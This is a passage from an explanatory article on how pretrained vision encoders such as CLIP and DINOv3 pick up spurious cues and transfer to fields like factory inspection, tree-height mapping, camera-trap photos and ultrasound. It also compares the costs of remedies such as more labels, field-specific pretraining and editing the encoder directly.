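The logo reduced performance only for the head trained on CLIP's features, while the people reduced it most for the heads trained on SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' features. The new images and the trained layer were the same in each case, so the differences come from the encoders. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute them to the pretraining objectives. Text in a picture helps CLIP match it to its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching crops of the same photo, and a person in the middle makes the crops easier to match.

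Similar faults turn up in factory inspection, where defects are too rare to supply many labelled examples. PatchCore, a common method, stores features of faultless products from a frozen pretrained network and flags any product whose features lie far from all of them. When Kauffmann and colleagues replaced the crude program that shrinks the photos with a smoother one, and changed nothing else, PatchCore's F1 score over five product types fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The pictures were better, but PatchCore had been relying partly on fine-grained noise. Blurring every image slightly before it entered the network raised the score to 0.97 with the old program and 0.96 with the new one.

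### Tree heights and wild animals

Tree-height maps are among the largest deployed uses of an adapted vision model. Governments and researchers use them to track forests and the carbon in them. *VibrantVS* (2024) describes how Meta built a global map at one-metre resolution from satellite pictures. A DINOv2 encoder turns each picture into features, a second network converts these into heights, and a third corrects and rescales the result. The training data included aircraft laser surveys, laser measurements from orbit and 9,000 tiles labelled as tree or no tree. *CHMv2* (2026) describes a later global map built on DINOv3.

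*Open-Canopy* (2024), a benchmark for predicting tree height from satellite images, found that CLIP and DINO encoders did worse than networks pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet, probably because satellite images show trees from above rather than from the side and differ from general photographs in data type and colour bands. Fine-tuning every layer also gave significantly better results than LoRA.

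Siméoni and colleagues then measured what field-specific pretraining adds. They trained one version of their largest DINOv3 network on web images and another on 493 million satellite images, froze both, and trained the same kind of head on each to predict tree height. On *Open-Canopy*, the satellite version had an average error of 2.02 metres, compared with the previous best of 2.42. The web version did worse than the satellite version but still beat the model behind Meta's earlier map on that benchmark. Both versions used the same network size, frozen layers and new images, so the difference probably comes from the pretraining images.

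These averages are a poor guide to the error in any particular forest. The satellite version was off by an average of 2.2 metres on the validation part of the main dataset and 3.2 metres on the test part. Since the error differs this much between two sets of images, it may be much larger still in a type of forest that neither the pretraining corpus nor the laser surveys cover. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, satellite classifiers adapted on North America misclassified most photos of Africa and Europe.

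For wildlife cameras, the evidence about base models is encouraging but indirect. Rost and colleagues cite a study in which frozen DINOv3 features grouped camera-trap photos by species almost as well as a method with access to labels, and better than BioCLIP 2, an encoder pretrained specifically on biology. This suggests that a head needs few labels, but it doesn't show whether a head trained at one set of sites works at another. Each camera's photos share a background, so a head can learn to associate a species with a particular clearing. That false association would come from the new images, whichever encoder the team chose.

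### What each remedy costs

Labelling more images is the simplest remedy, and it worked for the six classes of fetal ultrasound, where 5,700 labels made a general encoder nearly as good as a specialised one. Annotators label 50 to 100 underwater photos an hour. At that rate, 5,700 images would take 57 to 114 hours, and a sonographer's time costs more than theirs. The remedy also requires access to the model's weights. Glocker and colleagues had more than 13 times as many labelled X-rays, but the encoder's developers offered no way to update it.

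Further pretraining on unlabelled images from the field needs no annotators, and the resulting encoder can serve many tasks. Ambsdorf and colleagues used only two graphics processors and kept DINOv2's standard settings. They had tried to tune these settings, but each trial took about eight hours, and two runs with the same settings and random seed diverged so much that they couldn't tell which settings were better. The images were harder to get, since they came from ten years of a national screening programme and required approval from two Danish authorities. Conti and colleagues used 188,000 public images, but their best classifier had an F1 score of only 0.74.

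Fairly strong evidence shows that field-specific pretraining helps with missing coverage. It improved results in both fetal ultrasound studies and in tree-height mapping, where each comparison trained the same layers on the same new images. However, none of the three studies measured results for subgroups of patients or particular types of forest. Extra pretraining can also leave a false association in place or add one. PubMedCLIP was trained on radiology images after CLIP's original pretraining, but it still matched X-rays by their printed text.

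Downloading a specialised model takes little effort, but it may not help even if its subject matches the task. The tissue encoders beat DINOv3 by more than 12 points on slides, while USFM's frozen features were worse than those of every general encoder that Ambsdorf and colleagues tried. They blame its masked-image pretraining, which tends to give features that a linear head can't use, and the small share of fetal images in its corpus. Published comparisons may also overstate how well specialised models perform, as the chest X-ray label forecasts probably did, if the test images were in the pretraining corpus.

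Kauffmann and colleagues repaired a known false association directly in the base model by switching off the parts of an early CLIP layer that respond most to text. Accuracy on trucks with a logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on ordinary photos barely changed (85.0% to 85.2%). The edit takes little computing and benefits every later task that uses the encoder, except those that involve reading, such as recognising road signs. It requires weights that the developers have released, and the evidence for it so far is one repair on an eight-class task.
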